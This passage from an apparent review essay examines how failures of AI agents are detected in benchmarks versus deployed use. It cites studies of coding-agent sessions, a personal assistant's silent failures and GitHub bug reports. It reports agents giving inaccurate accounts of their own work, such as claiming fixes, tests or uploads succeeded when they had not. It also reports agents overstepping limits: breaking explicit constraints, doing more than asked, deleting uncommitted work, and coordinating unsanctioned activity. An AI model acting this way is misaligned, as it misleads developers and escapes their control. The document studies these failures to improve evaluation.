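Sebin and colleagues advise developers not to let an agent finish until a tool provides hard evidence of success, such as a cleared alert. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that this requirement is too weak. The agent carried out every action of the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but 672 of those runs still failed. In 340 of the failures, the only problem was that the service didn't recover properly, often because the fault had left a backlog or damaged records.

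In a separate test, a hidden process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent declared the fault resolved in 11 of 17 runs, each time after it had successfully written to the database in the moment before the fault came back. A rule requiring one successful check would not have prevented any of these 11 false declarations.

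## Agents in everyday use

In nearly all the studies so far, researchers set the tasks and used benchmarks to judge whether each run succeeded. Deployed agents work on whatever tasks their users give them, and their failures are counted only if someone notices them. Proportions measured on benchmarks may not apply to deployed agents because the systems are different, the tasks are different, or the failures are detected differently. The difference in detection is easy to overlook, but it can change a published failure profile even when an agent fails exactly as it did on the benchmark.

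### The systems that companies deploy

Researchers can rarely label the failures of a commercial system, because assigning MAST's labels takes the full trace, which a company can withhold. They can still measure a closed system's success rate by checking whether its finished programs work. Cemri and colleagues name Manus, the closed agent that inspired OpenManus, among the systems behind MAST-Data. But their table lists no Manus runs, and the runs it does list add up to the full 1,642, so the dataset seems to contain no labelled Manus traces.

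Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed developers about 86 systems in production or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Not every respondent answered every question.

| Feature | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before a person intervenes | At most 10 in 68% of systems, fewer than 5 in 47% | Survey |
| Human evaluation of the output | 74% | Survey |
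| Workflow with steps fixed in advance | 80% | Interviews |
| Closed-source base model | 85% | Interviews |
| Software built in-house | 85% | Interviews |
| Use of an existing framework | 61% | Survey |

The step limits make these agents very different from research systems. The software repairs in TRAIL, for example, averaged about 33 steps without supervision. One interviewed team's agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looking up the coverage, reviewing the medical need and identifying risks, in that order. Such an agent has little chance to drift from its task or continue after finishing, so it probably repeats steps less than ChatDev does. It can still make a bad judgement within a step. Where an engineer approves each action, a wrong proposal may be rejected without being recorded in any failure dataset.

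These are only expectations, since Pan and colleagues didn't label failures by type. Their interviews suggest two problems that benchmarks rarely include. Teams struggle to connect agents to old software with its own security rules, and updating the base model can break prompts written for the previous one. Some teams therefore keep running the old model alongside the new one.

The tasks also differ. The agents are used most in finance, technology and corporate services, whereas MAST-Data consists mostly of programming and mathematics. Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case in which compilers and test suites give quick feedback. The developers of the insurance agent may learn of a mistake only from a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

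Only three of the 20 interviewed teams used an outside framework, compared with 61 percent in the survey. Chance can't explain the gap, because 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true share of at most about 36 percent. The difference probably comes from how the samples were recruited. The interviews began with large technology companies in the researchers' own network, while the survey reached people through agent courses and meetups, where frameworks may be more popular. LangChain and LangGraph led the survey with 25 percent, and neither is among MAST's seven systems. The survey describes use in 2025, and the researchers warn against treating its percentages as fixed.

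### What developers object to

Coding agents are an exception to the problem of access, because some developers publish their sessions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions with agents such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Of these, 14,789 came from chat histories that developers saved with the tool SpecStory and put in public GitHub repositories. The other 5,785 came from developers who opted into public logging through another tool, Entire.io.

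No benchmark measures whether these sessions succeeded, so Tang and colleagues looked for moments when the developer corrected the agent or objected. They call such a breakdown misalignment. For example, a developer who wants separate pages asks for pagination, the agent builds an endlessly scrolling list, and the developer objects.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, since an objection in one message may make sense only in light of an instruction several messages earlier. It had to support every episode with quotations. Because it sometimes flagged behaviour that hadn't bothered the developer, it checked in a second pass whether the quotations supported the claim, and kept 16,118 of 29,896 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

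The percentages of episodes in this table add up to more than 100 because an episode can have several symptoms. The shares of labels are calculated, and the last column is an interpretation that is not part of the study.

| Symptom | Episodes | Share of labels | Closest MAST mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 29% | Disobey task specification |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 21% | Fail to ask for clarification |
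| Inaccurate report of its own work | 22.6% | 17% | Partly the three verification modes |
| Faulty implementation | 17.8% | 14% | None |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.6% | 9% | None |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 8% | Partly disobey role specification and task derailment |
| Malformed commands or tool calls | 2.9% | 2% | None |

About a quarter of the labels concern faulty code, wrong diagnoses and malformed commands, and MAST has no failure modes for these. It could still cover a missing or careless check of the faulty code. Inaccurate self-reports partly match MAST's modes, because an agent that claims success too early has usually checked too little. But MAST has no label for the false claim itself, which matters more when a developer relies on it than in a benchmark that doesn't score what the agent says about its work.

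Some MAST failure modes, including information withholding and ignoring another agent's input, have no counterpart in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied. They merged the output of any subagents into the main agent's messages, so failures between agents would be hard to see in their data. The study therefore can't show whether inter-agent misalignment is as common in everyday use as in MAST's pooled percentages.

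Deployed coding agents fail differently in the command line than in a code editor. Command-line agents violated constraints in 49 percent of episodes, compared with 32 percent for editor agents. Faulty implementations were less common in the command line, at 8 percent compared with 23 percent. The distance between the two failure profiles, measured on shares of labels, is 0.20. These differences shrink but remain when only SpecStory sessions are counted. The two groups also differ in which agents people used and what work they gave them, so the cause could be the interface, the agent or the work.

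### Costs to developers and change over time

In Tang and colleagues' study, 90.5 percent of episodes wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but didn't damage anything. Another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, for instance when an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work. These proportions are rough, because GPT-5.4's severity ratings agreed with the experts' in only 64 percent of a test sample.

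Only 9.3 percent of conversations show how an episode ended. Among these, the agent fixed the problem after an objection in 91.5 percent of cases and corrected itself in 3 percent. Coding agents may correct themselves more often than this suggests, because an episode enters the data only if the developer objects. The data therefore usually omit mistakes that an agent repairs before anyone complains.

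Misalignment per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better agents may explain part of the fall, but so may the growing number of command-line sessions, which have 0.05 misalignment episodes per message, compared with 0.13 in editors. Over the same period, the share of episodes involving constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports rose, while the share involving wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty implementations fell. These changes went in the same direction in editors and in the command line.

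Agents may have improved faster at writing code than at following instructions about how to write it, without violating constraints more often. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes tests because passing tests is easier to measure than obedience or honesty. Their data fit this explanation but can't be used to test it, since most of the logs don't record which model the agent used.

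### Failures that raise no alarm

Developers can object only to failures they notice. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied failures that at first went unnoticed in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant has been running continuously since March 2026. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, stores notes, and sends its owner messages and daily digests. It has more than 4,000 automated tests and 827 other checks.

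Between April and June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked healthy. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating system | 1 | A script that worked on the development machine failed on the Mac in production |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A component looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
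| Error hidden or stripped of its cause | 5 | An alert said only "Bad Gateway" when a free quota had run out |
| Fabrication from polluted input | 4 | The assistant reported a crisis that never happened |
| Missed operational step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

The invented crisis began when one malformed character in a scraped text caused a request to fail. A logging mistake then stored the error messages where the next model expected news items, and that model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The assistant sent it out as a normal digest. Nothing had crashed, and every test still passed. The most important repair was a single operator that sent error messages to a separate channel.

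The 13-hour silence began when the agent wrote "task complete" in a file it mistook for a notepad. The software treated any text in that file as an instruction to answer every message with a code word, which another component then removed, so the user received nothing. In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive failed because the operating system denied access. It also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty results that looked normal.

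A dataset of failed benchmark tasks would probably contain none of these incidents. A benchmark starts every run itself, so nobody can forget to schedule one, and it has a known answer to check the result against. A job that never starts leaves no trace for a judge to read. The digest about the crisis would leave a trace, but the run would look like a completed task unless someone checked whether the crisis was real. Cemri and colleagues also labelled successful runs, but this helps only if the fault is visible in the trace.

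People found about 70 percent of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output. Unit tests found almost none, because a failure that a test catches immediately isn't counted as silent. An audit of the first 15 incidents found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, though with only 15 incidents the true prevention rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The checks that Wu added afterwards would stop 13 of the 15 from recurring.

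The 22 incidents can't be used to estimate how common each type of failure is in general. Fabrication accounts for 4 of them, or 18 percent, but even if the incidents were a random sample, the 95 percent interval would run from about 7 to 39 percent. All of them come from one assistant with one owner, and an assistant that doesn't write digests would have fewer chances to report error messages as news. Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, which also drafted the paper, and no independent annotator checked the classification. Any failure still undetected in June is missing. Wu expects the same types of failure to recur in other long-running assistants but doesn't claim they will occur at the same rates.

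### How detection shapes a profile

The effect of detection on a profile is simple to write down. Let $r_k$ be the average number of failures of type $k$ in a run, and $d_k$ the probability that a study detects such a failure. The published share then tends towards

$$\text{observed share}_k = \frac{r_k\,d_k}{\sum_j r_j\,d_j}$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes tool errors and planning errors equally often. Users report 60 percent of the tool errors, which stop the program with an error message, but only 10 percent of the planning errors, which lead to a mediocre answer. Tool errors then make up 86 percent of the reports. Collecting more reports of the same kind would make this figure more precise but no closer to the true 50 percent.

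The coding sessions have the same problem. Tang and colleagues note that developers tend to object in writing when an agent breaks a rule but may fix a small bug themselves without comment. Faulty implementations are therefore probably more common, relative to constraint violations, than the table suggests. Experts could estimate how many failures went unreported by examining a random sample of sessions in which nobody complained. The study checked its coverage only by testing whether GPT-5.4 had found the objections present in the sessions.

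In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) applied one taxonomy to 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 reported on GitHub, mostly in bug reports and proposed code changes, and found that the two sets differed greatly.

| Failure | GitHub | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| An external tool or API failed | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| The agent misused a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
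| The agent misinterpreted what it perceived | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| The agent planned badly | 0.7% | 8.1% |

Li and colleagues also sorted the failures by which of six abilities they involved, such as reasoning or acting on the environment. The distance between the GitHub failures and those from the papers across these abilities is at least 0.48. The difference in action failures remained when the analysis accounted for several failures coming from the same project or paper.

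Developers may report more tool failures, and researchers more planning failures, because of what each group notices and records. An unavailable API produces an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report, while a poor plan often produces nothing so definite. Researchers who study reasoning also have less interest in reporting a broken connection. Li and colleagues say that their shares show which failures are visible in each source, not how common they are.

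A benchmark's final score is a method of detection too, and it misses errors that don't decide the outcome. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro look for such errors in 1,828 benchmark traces, more than half of them attributed to MAST. They found at least one in 54 percent of successful runs and 75 percent of failed runs. (The paper counts 223 HyperAgent traces where MAST lists only 30, but all of these failed, so the figure for successful runs doesn't depend on them.)

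How often agents appear to correct their own errors depends on who detects the errors. In the benchmark traces, agents corrected 20 percent of the errors themselves and worked around another 14 percent. In the coding sessions, the agent corrected itself in only 3 percent of the visibly resolved episodes. Huang and colleagues counted errors whether or not anyone complained, so the two figures could differ this much even if the agents behaved the same way.

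Some of the errors that seemed not to matter did affect the result. Huang and colleagues restarted failed runs just before an error, once with the original step and once with a corrected one. In four of seven combinations of system and benchmark, the share of runs that then succeeded was 23 to 46 percentage points higher with the corrected step. In the other three, including both web research benchmarks, the correction had no clear effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, also wrote the corrections, so part of the gain on multiple-choice questions may come from corrections that revealed the answer.

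### Failures outside the taxonomy

Li and colleagues compared their 65 failure types with MAST's 14 modes and found that 63 percent of the GitHub failures belong to types with no MAST counterpart. When they inspected 50 randomly chosen failures individually, they judged that MAST could not describe 78 percent of them, so the figure depends on the method. Much of the gap comes from failures outside the agent. Tools and services that the agent doesn't control, and other external conditions, caused about 47 percent of the GitHub failures.

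Everyday use alone doesn't explain the gap, since 67 percent of the failures from research papers have no MAST counterpart either. MAST's developers concentrated on organisation, coordination and checking, and never claimed to cover everything. But this means that the shares in a deployed agent's MAST profile are percentages of only the failures that fit a MAST category. If an unreliable API causes half of the agent's failures, those failures may not appear in the profile at all.

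Agents that work for different people add further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures in teams whose members keep their information private and answer to separate users. Sharing a fact may serve one user and harm another, so withholding information, a failure mode in MAST, can be either a fault or what the agent should do. Some of the paper's failure modes have no MAST counterpart. The paper also says that three MAST modes, conversation reset, loss of conversation history and step repetition, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. But single agents repeated their own steps in the web and IT studies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about step repetition.

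METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that used a shared message board to coordinate unsanctioned activity. A taxonomy of failed coordination doesn't capture this behavior because the agents coordinated successfully.

### The case for transfer

Despite these differences, every method of detecting failures found weak verification. Cemri and colleagues saw agents check only whether code compiled or contained leftover TODO comments, although the agents' prompts asked for thorough checks. One chess program passed ChatDev's review even though it broke the rules of chess. In the coding sessions, agents claimed that tests or uploads had succeeded, but the developer's next message showed that they hadn't. In Wu's assistant, 67 of the automated checks ran empty code for months and always passed. Verification was also the stronger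 models' most persistent failure on IT incidents.

The empty checks were an ordinary software bug, while the chess program failed because an agent accepted too little evidence. Despite these different causes, a developer of a new system has good reason to expect some weakness of this kind before measuring anything.

Researchers have also been able to use MAST's definitions on systems that its developers never studied. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies them to multi-agent systems that adapt how their agents collaborate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov matched their pipeline's overconfident football forecast to MAST's category for inadequate checking. MAST's categories don't cover most of the failures that Li and colleagues collected, but each of its 14 modes corresponds to at least one of their failure types.

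Inaccurate self-reports make up 17 percent of the labels in the coding sessions, not far below the 21 to 24 percent for task verification in MAST's pooled figures. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because Tang and colleagues counted false claims that developers noticed, while MAST counted poor checks that a judge found in the log.
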